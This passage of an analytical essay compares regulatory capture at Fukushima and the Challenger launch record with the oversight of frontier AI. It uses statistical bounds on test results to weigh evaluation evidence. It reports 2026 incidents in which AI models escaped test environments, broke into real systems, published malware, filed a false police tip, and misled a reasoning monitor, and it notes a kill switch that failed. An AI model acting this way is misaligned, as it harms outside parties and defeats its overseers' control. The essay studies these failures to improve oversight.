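Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed ten people, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a former president of the Science Council of Japan, to investigate the accident. They interviewed 1,167 people and had the power to demand documents. They set out their conclusions in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) and in a Japanese digest, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 ダイジェスト版*.

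The investigators found that TEPCO knew more than the regulators did and used this advantage to press for weaker or later rules, mostly through the industry's lobbying group, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. TEPCO feared that new rules would keep its existing reactors out of service for longer and make its past safety claims harder to defend in court. The regulators had approved the plants themselves, and they worried that a stricter rule might help anyone who sued over that approval.

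One decision shows how far the regulators had come to rely on the companies. In 1993 the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that operators did not have to plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, because it was unlikely and the plants could withstand it. The investigators discovered that the regulator had got the operators to write the justification. NISA ignored several requests for evidence of such dealings, and the investigators had to use their legal powers to get it. In March 2011 the earthquake and tsunami cut the power that cooled the reactors, and three cores melted. (The English summary names NISA as the body that asked for the justification, but the summary's Global edition defers to the Japanese text wherever the two differ.)

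The regulators were equally accommodating about earthquakes. After new guidelines in 2006, NISA told operators to check whether their older reactors met them. TEPCO promised a final report by June 2009, then privately put it off until January 2016. TEPCO and NISA knew the plant needed reinforcing, but TEPCO had done none of the work on Units 1 to 3 by the time of the accident. NISA treated the work as voluntary and let the delay pass, as it did with tsunami protection.

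NISA knew about the delays, so ignorance can't explain this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US regulators required every American nuclear plant to have equipment and training for a total loss of power. NISA learned of these measures but did not tell the Japanese operators. The investigators thought the accident might not have happened if NISA had passed on the information and TEPCO had acted on it.

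The Japanese digest describes the result as a "reversed relationship" between the regulator and the regulated. It calls this regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the industry's interests instead of the public's, and lists the regulators' lack of expertise among the causes. Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown* adds that retired officials often took jobs in the industry they had overseen, and that 11 of the 19 members of a 2005 panel on nuclear safety standards came from the industry. The paper found no evidence that NISA was short of money, so even a well-funded regulator can become dependent on the companies.

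John Downer, who studies technological risk at Bristol University, argues that accounts of Fukushima tend to protect the credibility of the wider nuclear industry. Blaming the disaster on a captured regulator, for example, implies that countries with honest regulators have little to fear. Downer also argues that people who allege deception should allow for real ambiguity in complex technical knowledge. His paper *Disowning Fukushima* points to a substantial body of research suggesting that nobody can reliably calculate the probability of a catastrophic nuclear accident. If so, honest and independent experts might have approved the plant too.

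This objection has some force against Kurokawa's foreword to the English report, which called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed national habits such as a reluctance to question authority. Kurokawa and a co-author later described it as a failure of governance rather than of technology, the kind of account Downer distrusts. The objection is weaker against the specific findings. Nobody had to calculate a probability to see that TEPCO was years late with its earthquake checks. And if nobody could estimate the chance of a long blackout, the regulators had less reason to let the companies ignore it.

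Japan replaced its regulators after the accident. Koppenborg writes in *Japan’s Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* that the new Nuclear Regulation Authority resisted capture and imposed safety rules that raised the power companies' costs. It has ruled against the industry even though it probably still depends on the companies for much of its information about their reactors, as nuclear regulators always do.

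### Telling capture from dependence

After a disaster, it is easy to accuse a regulator of having been captured by the industry it oversees. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that scholars and journalists often infer capture from little more than a motive. They define it as a repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, which the industry intends and works to bring about. To prove capture, an accuser must give an account of the public interest that critics could dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the shift and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

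Carpenter and Moss cite a letter from 1892 as an example of weak evidence of capture. The corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. Olney thought the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while doing very little, and would gradually adopt the railways' point of view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the companies captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss say it shows only that one interested observer expected this to happen.

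The evidence from Fukushima is much stronger. The public's interest in avoiding a meltdown is hard to dispute, the regulators repeatedly postponed or weakened safety measures, and investigators found that TEPCO had lobbied them to do so. The least certain point is how much the lobbying mattered, because the regulators also feared lawsuits and NISA's parent ministry wanted the reactors to keep running. The regulators might have made some of the same decisions even if TEPCO had never contacted them.

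A regulator can meet none of Carpenter and Moss's conditions and still rely heavily on the industry. It may use a company's data, hire its former engineers and ask its staff to explain how a system works, then rule against the company. An outsider can look for signs of either condition:

| What to check | Signs of dependence | Signs of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | The regulator cannot repeat the company's tests | The regulator could repeat the tests but avoids doing so |
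| Reasons for decisions | Officials ask the company for data and explanations | Officials ask the company to justify a decision that favours it |
| Deadlines | Work is late because the regulator has too few specialists to review it | Deadlines slip whenever the company wants, without a penalty |
| Rulings | Some go against the company, even when they rest on its data | Rulings favour the company despite contrary evidence from the regulator's own staff |
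| Records | Officials asked for technical help | The company lobbied for a result and got it |

Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation. For instance, a regulator might extend a deadline because the work was difficult. A pattern is more informative, especially if officials' private messages show they knew the public reason for a decision was not the real one.

Carpenter and Moss also think that capture is usually a matter of degree. In what they call weak capture, an industry makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. A captured safety agency may therefore be worth repairing. They call capture corrosive when companies get rules or enforcement weakened, rather than getting rules that keep out competitors. TEPCO's influence was corrosive in this sense, and this is the kind of capture people usually fear in AI.

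*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions, which is a reason to look for capture but doesn't show that it has happened.

### The US centre

The US government's main body for testing frontier AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings the 2026 total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

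Despite its size, the centre had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had led work on aligning models at OpenAI. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him after four days, reportedly in part because the administration disliked Anthropic. A successor resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as the centre's acting director.

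The centre then became much less visible. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with developers, without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By August members of Congress were asking why. The centre kept testing, so the immediate effect was that outsiders could no longer compare its findings with the developers' own.

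The White House has also taken more direct control of the centre's work. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

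A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people outside the government think a centre close to the president might get more attention and money. Critics worry that officials will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the AI industry. Both predictions are plausible, and the halt in publication makes it hard for outsiders to tell which is coming true.

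The centre already had little influence over the government's largest decisions about AI. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model concerned only days before Anthropic took it offline, but by Transformer's account the tests had little effect on the outcome. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

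This episode counts against the idea that AI companies simply control the US government, since one of them temporarily lost access to its market. It is less reassuring about safety, because officials who can block a model without relying on their own experts' tests can also approve one that way.

### The UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The two published comparisons put AISI's budget at between $80 million and $90 million a year. Like the US centre, it has no direct regulatory powers, so it cannot order a developer to fix a model or delay a release.

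It seems to have more influence over the rest of its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and advises regulators that do have legal powers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. These two appointments show that an institute can recruit leaders with both technical knowledge and strong ties to government, though they are too few to show where most of the staff worked before.

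The best public evidence of AISI's technical ability comes from the developers. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that the US centre found. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers choose what to list and the US centre may have reported vulnerabilities privately. But AISI has three times as many people as the US centre, so it will probably find more.

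AISI's findings are good evidence that it doesn't rely on developers' judgment, but it still needs their permission for early access to models. The findings also don't show what AISI would do if a developer rejected its advice. NISA had legal powers that it didn't use. AISI is skilled but lacks such powers, so it would have to persuade the developer, or someone else in government, to act.

### A small community

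The people who check frontier AI often know one another, and some have worked for the companies they check. Christiano moved from OpenAI to the US centre and by September 2026 had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. At about the same time, an Anthropic employee left to join METR, the nonprofit evaluator. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out METR staff and other evaluators for their closeness to the companies and their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long paid attention to risks from advanced AI.

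The most specific complaint concerns METR's role in investigating the hack of Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's agents. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that the appointment came only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to judging its models.

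METR's answer deals with the most obvious financial conflict but only partly with the personal one, because people can foresee a future job or board seat, and even a scrupulous investigator may hesitate to damage a spouse's prospects. There is no evidence that this happened here. Disclosing the relationship and letting someone else lead the investigation would have removed most of the doubt with little downside.

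Shared funders are another possible link. Transformer, an AI news outlet, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, and its article on reforming the US centre refers to the ideas of a Coefficient Giving policy director. The disclosure lets readers take the connection into account. However, a foundation that funds evaluators, policy researchers and the journalists who cover them could make one view look like several independent ones, even without instructing anyone.

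A shared outlook between regulators and companies is harder to detect than a shared employer. *Both eyes open* (2023) warns that when both recruit from the same pool of qualified people, they may fall into groupthink about what the risks are, perhaps to their own benefit. It isn't obvious which way this would skew their judgment. Evaluators who came to AI because they feared a catastrophe may be stricter than the public would be about dangerous abilities, but pay less attention to harms their colleagues rarely discuss. A developer's safety team drawn from the same circle would probably overlook the same harms.

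Even this would not be enough to show capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because they recognise cultural capture only where companies deliberately set out to bring it about. Researchers who already held the same beliefs as one another before the companies existed would not qualify. They could still miss the same danger, so a shared outlook can cause joint failure without capture.

*Both eyes open* proposes many private regulators with overlapping duties, on the theory that a company would find it harder to win over all of them. This might help against bribery or pressure, but it would do less about groupthink if the regulators all hired the same kind of people. An institute could instead add specialists from other fields, such as fraud investigators or hospital safety officers, and ask them to look for problems that AI researchers tend to ignore.

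Excluding everyone with industry experience would probably make matters worse, because an agency without such people has to accept more of what companies tell it. When the White House removed Burns, the US centre lost a director who knew from the inside how a leading developer worked. One White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and need to agree among themselves on what they want. NISA reasoned similarly when it left the earthquake work to TEPCO. Hiring former industry staff would be safer than having none if they observed the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors and stayed out of decisions about their old employer.

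### What press coverage can show

Most of the public evidence about CAISI's troubles comes from journalists. Researchers can look for capture more systematically by collecting news stories about AI policy and marking every passage that describes a company influencing a rule or an official. They can then see which tactics reporters describe most often, such as lobbying, hiring former officials or funding research, and investigators can check specific claims against official records.

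The resulting numbers are hard to interpret. Private disputes between companies and regulators rarely make the news, whichever side wins, and many stories may describe the same event. For example, the public learned of CAISI's move towards the White House from a Reuters summary of another outlet's report, and then from an Associated Press story based on two anonymous former officials. A careless count could record this as two cases.

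Whoever counts the cases must also decide which ones qualify. Burns's removal harmed a researcher with ties to Anthropic and may have pleased Anthropic's competitors, but nobody has shown that any company asked for it. If the count includes any story about something that might benefit a company, the total will be large and will fail Carpenter and Moss's test. If inclusion requires proof of intent, many real cases will be left out because reporters could not get the documents. In Japan, for example, the strongest evidence came from papers that NISA gave up only when legally compelled.

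ProMarket suggests checking agencies' decisions against an agreed index of regulatory capture, but acknowledges that no such index exists and that few unbiased people are available to apply it. Counting decisions would at least include the cases a company lost. For AI, a researcher could list every serious fault that a government institute reported to a developer, then record whether the developer fixed it before release and whether the public heard about it. Only the institutes and the developers currently have that information.

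### Why the US centre stopped publishing

The centre's smaller budget explains some of the difference between the two institutes. With $10 million or $15 million a year, it can examine fewer models and hire fewer specialists. But it published assessments until June, when the administration stopped it, and a larger budget would not have changed that decision.

Industry influence is possible but unproven. Developers may benefit if the government keeps their models' faults quiet, and officials and business leaders sympathetic to the industry took part in the arguments over Mythos. However, OpenAI had publicly asked for more money and support for the centre. That request is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, since official approval could help it sell its products. Still, it fits poorly with the idea that the leading developers wanted to silence the centre. Showing capture would require evidence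 that a company sought the halt in publication, perhaps through the White House, and helped bring it about.

The evidence fits political control best. The White House removed the centre's director, the administration stopped the reports, and White House officials have taken a growing role in managing the staff. This was easy because no law sets out the centre's responsibilities, and no official or developer has to act on its findings.

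Political control and industry capture can look the same to the public. NISA knew about a danger and let the company delay. CAISSI may find a danger, report it to the White House and have no way to tell anyone else. In either case, customers and other governments hear nothing and may assume there was no danger.

One bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million and have the centre license the organisations that audit AI models. Some lawmakers want to move the centre out of the Commerce Department because that department's main job is to promote economic growth. NISA had a similar conflict, since its parent ministry promoted nuclear power. But every department answers to the president, so a move would do little to protect the centre from the White House. A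 legal duty to publish its findings, leaving out details that would help an attacker, would make those findings harder for companies or politicians to suppress.

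## AI's short operating history

Even a skilled regulator who is free to publish needs evidence. In older industries, much of it comes from a technology's operating history, the record of accidents, near misses and uneventful use from which engineers can estimate how often it fails. Frontier AI has a much shorter history, which could make a repeat of past joint failures either less or more likely. A long run of good results can make everyone overconfident, as rising house prices did before 2008, and a short record is less likely to have that effect. But a short record also gives people little to check an optimistic estimate against.

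### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the solid-fuel booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he examined how NASA had estimated the risk.

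Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. The engineers' figure was closer to the record of earlier rockets. About 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and the range safety officer thought great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100.

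Both groups could point to the same 24 flights. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79, or 79 per cent.

If the risk of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of a clean record was 99.98 per cent. A clean record was likely either way, so it was very weak evidence of who was right. NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

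Hot gas damaged O-rings on several of the 24 flights. These were warnings, but each time the Shuttle came home safely, NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, found the damage easier to accept. Feynman compared this reasoning to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. When gas eroded a seal by a third of its radius, officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

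The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The Rogers commission later included the undamaged flights, and the pattern became obvious. Seals had been damaged on all four of the coldest launches, but on only three of the other 20. Minor damage was common enough that 24 flights were sufficient to identify its cause, but they gave almost no indication of how often a Shuttle would be lost.

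### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much a clean record can prove. Suppose a system fails with some unknown probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we look for the value of *p* at which such a record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

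(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives *np* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system has run n times without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a formula known as the rule of three. For the Shuttle's 24 flights before Challenger, this gives 3/24, or about 12 per cent, so the record ruled out only failure rates worse than about one flight in eight. To support the managers' figure of one loss in 100,000 flights, NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take more than 800 years at one a day.

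AI evaluators can run trials much faster. If a model never misbehaves in 10,000 tasks that give it the chance, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. That is much lower than the Shuttle's, but a model that carried out a million similar tasks a day could still fail up to 300 times a day. This might be tolerable if a failure meant a rude reply, but not if it meant breaking into someone's computer.

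Even this bound holds only if the evaluators notice every failure and the trials are independent. If they notice only half the failures, the bound doubles. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 tasks repeated 100 times each, and a model either always fails a given task or never does, the evaluators have done only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3 per cent.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose they cover 99 per cent of the situations that the model will meet. In the remaining 1 per cent, the model could fail every time without the evaluators knowing, so the bound on its overall failure rate is

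0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103, or about 1 in 97.

Running the same tests another million times would not bring the estimated risk of failure below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had the same problem. The air at Challenger's launch was about 8°C colder than at any earlier launch, so previous flights had not tested the Shuttle in such cold.

The bound no longer applies once the developer retrains the model, because the 10,000 runs tested a different system. The new model may well behave like the old one, but the developer needs separate evidence to show that. It also needs new evidence if customers give the model new tools or much longer tasks. An airline's thousandth flight in an unchanged aircraft adds to the evidence from the first 999, whereas a frontier developer may replace its best model several times a year.

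In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that every frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, should have structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. But OpenAI concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it is hard to make such a case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

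### Failures too rare to test for

In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked whether anyone could show that software was reliable enough to control an airliner. A common target was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Their paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that testing before the software went into use could not show that it met this target.

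Suppose that someone has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate, and has watched it run for *t* hours without a failure. On a standard way of updating beliefs from evidence, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After one year without a failure, there is an even chance of another such year but only a 1 in 11 chance of ten more. The observer would have to see a billion hours without a failure, more than 100,000 years, to expect even odds of a billion more.

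An observer usually has other evidence about the program, such as how carefully its programmers worked or how similar programs have performed. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evidence was useful but could not close such a large gap. Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about experiments on life-critical software. The practical alternative is to design the wider system so that its safety depends less on the software.

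A developer could partly overcome the problem of time by running a million copies of an AI model at once, which would accumulate a billion operating hours in under six weeks. Giving all those copies realistic work and recognising every failure would be much harder.

### The near misses of 2026

More than a billion people use AI, so developers have a large record of everyday faults such as invented facts and bad advice. They have much less experience with models working alone for hours with access to other computers. They gained more of this experience from a series of near misses in the summer and autumn of 2026.

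OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of the runs, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. One model also published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

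The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told that they had no internet access. They did have it, because Anthropic and the outside evaluator that built the exercises had misunderstood each other. The earliest intrusions dated from April, but neither company noticed any until Anthropic discovered them in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them either.

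A clean sample can also easily mislead. If Anthropic had read only 10,000 of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, it would have had about a 64 per cent chance of seeing none of the six.

The first review missed some relevant runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July the company had treated the incidents mainly as an operational mistake, because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. The company's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

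The UK AISI, a government institute, had a similar experience. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did in such tests, but has since changed that practice.

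OpenAI noticed its next escape much sooner. On 20 September a research model reached an outside chatbot from a restricted training environment. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the run took two and a half hours, according to 吴's *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026). TechSpot also reported in the headline of *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that the kill switch failed.

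OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to restart the run involved but kept its public products running, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). By November it was training its models offline and could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The escape had exposed a specific weakness, which OpenAI appears to have fixed within two months.

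On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more incidents from tests and internal use of its models. The models had exploited software flaws, bypassed restrictions on data and submitted forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal.

In one of these incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade destructive submissions but did not rule out filling in forms. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model submitted the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later, on 28 September. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's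 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it more than a week after that and then found that their system had marked it as spam.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch similar actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This should prevent a repeat, but it makes the tests less like real use. A model that behaves well offline may still misbehave when a customer connects it to the internet, so Anthropic will need other evidence of how its models behave online.

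### Whether near misses teach anything

A year before these incidents, Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that such events would make AI much safer. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they argue that people get used to warnings. In their account, observers dismiss a model's first escape attempts because these look contrived or incompetent. Slightly better attempts are no longer news, and by the time one succeeds, it is too late to respond.

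Their doubts about tests on weak systems also apply to accidents. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so people may not be able to tell from the damage what stronger systems could do. A disaster caused by a weaker system could even lead people to choose the wrong remedy. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, for example, developers might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against the next one.

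Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some fields learn from disaster. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. Six of the next seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the engineers could do this because they understood every part of the machine and were already close to a design that worked. AI developers cannot trace bad behaviour to its source in the same way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

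The events of 2026 support part of this argument. Anthropic easily found the faulty internet connection, but it could not find a single root cause in training for the way Claude Mythos 5 had misread the evidence. Still, it learned more than Yudkowsky and Soares expected. Researchers restarted the model partway through its task and changed what it saw. Hints that the targets were real made little difference, but unambiguous proof made it stop. Additional alignment training also reduced this kind of biased reasoning in a separate test.

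Some of these findings may apply to stronger models. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. A more capable model might be even more persuasive, so it is useful to have found this weakness early. The evidence that newer models behave better is weaker. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

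The response was also larger than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares had described in 2025. Both companies paused some training, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Leaders of both companies supported calls to slow AI development, but *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

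The steam power industry learned even though its engineers began with a poor understanding of the danger. In the early nineteenth century, some people thought boilers exploded because the water inside turned into a flammable gas. Researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested this theory in the 1830s and rejected it. Boiler makers could start further from the right answer than NASA was in 1967 because they could keep investigating while individual boilers failed.

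Congress was slow to learn how to regulate steamboats, and many people died in the meantime. In 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress required inspections that year, but did not define what counted as safe. In 1852, after more disasters, it required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. Enforcement remained patchy, and in 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Congress did not create a national inspection service with broad powers to set and enforce the rules until 1871.

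An organisation can also learn too narrowly from a failure. After Challenger, NASA stopped flying for more than two and a half years and redesigned the booster joint, and the new joint caused no further disasters. The Shuttle then made 87 successful flights. During many of them, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the spacecraft, and managers came to treat this as routine. In 2003 foam damaged Columbia's wing, and the spacecraft broke up on its return, killing another seven astronauts. NASA had fixed the joint but still accepted damage that had not yet caused a disaster.

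### What learning requires

Accidents make a technology safer only if enough people survive them to change how they use it. Every AI incident of 2026 met this condition. The dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether it will still hold when models are much stronger. It is more likely to hold if abilities grow gradually. But if a system could hide its intentions until it could win, a long record of minor incidents would not include the failure that mattered, just as the 24 Shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster did not include a launch in freezing weather.

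People must also find out about the failures. An exploding boiler was hard to miss, but the false murder tip went into a spam folder and the affected companies overlooked the intrusions. Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from the developers. They deserve credit for publishing this information, but outsiders can't tell whether companies that disclosed less had fewer incidents or looked less carefully. The number of reported incidents can therefore rise because models behave worse or because monitoring improves.

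Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four break-ins and to give it access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. This could reveal some of what the company missed. But estimating how often models misbehave across the industry would require similar access to every leading developer, and a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

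Finally, people need time to apply a lesson before the technology changes. American lawmakers improved the rules for steamboats between 1838 and 1871, and boilers worked on the same principles throughout. Anthropic found the January break-in about seven months after it happened. The model involved was an early version of one that newer models had already replaced. The company had also changed its training considerably since then, which was one reason it studied that incident less closely than the others.

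## Early attention to catastrophic risk

Steamboats and the Space Shuttle became safer after people had died. In AI, company heads, leading scientists and governments warned of catastrophe before one had happened, and some people take this as a reason to expect oversight to work better. They argue that companies, regulators and experts who are already looking for a danger should be less likely to miss it. This argument assumes that nobody paid such attention before the earlier disasters, and that attention leads to protection.

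The attention to AI is easy to document. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* recounts. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had compiled it, and more than 350 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. That November, 28 countries, among them the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. US politicians of both parties have since talked about losing control of superintelligent machines, in remarks collected in If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a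 real threat?*

### Pichai's expectation that humanity will rally

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has suggested that the danger partly limits itself. In a 2025 interview, the podcaster Lex Fridman put the chance that AI would destroy human civilisation at about 10 per cent and asked for Pichai's estimate. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* shows that Pichai gave no figure, but he considered the risk high and expected humanity to rally against it. He said that a large organisation can achieve almost anything if everyone in it works towards the same goal, but that it is very hard to organise all of humanity that way. He thought a high enough risk of doom would unite people because at some point everybody would want to prevent the disaster, which he called "a self-modulating aspect".

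Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it is insane for the head of a company to race ahead with a technology he thinks endangers everyone and hope humanity will deal with the risks he is helping to create. This is a fair criticism of Pichai's conduct, but it doesn't show that his forecast is wrong. People often do respond more strongly as a danger grows.

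The forecast could fail because of timing, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the damage AI could do doubles every six months, and that a law takes two years to go from first alarm to enforcement. When the law takes effect, the potential damage will be

2⁴ = 16 times

what it was when people became alarmed, and the law may be far too weak. If the damage doubled only every four years, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.4, and Pichai's mechanism would have a good chance of working.

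Google's record shows little sign of an early response to catastrophic risk. In March 2023, after an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, CEO Sundar Pichai would not commit the company to a pause (Mollman 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*).

### Warnings before the earlier disasters

The earlier disasters also had early warnings. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presented his paper *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that pay schemes rewarded bankers and fund managers for taking risks that brought steady profits in most years and, rarely, an enormous loss. He warned that after such a loss, banks might stop trusting one another and the interbank lending market could freeze, as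 it did in 2007 and 2008. The IMF could not give orders to American banks, but Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve and was in the audience, had much more power to act. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called the paper's premise misguided.

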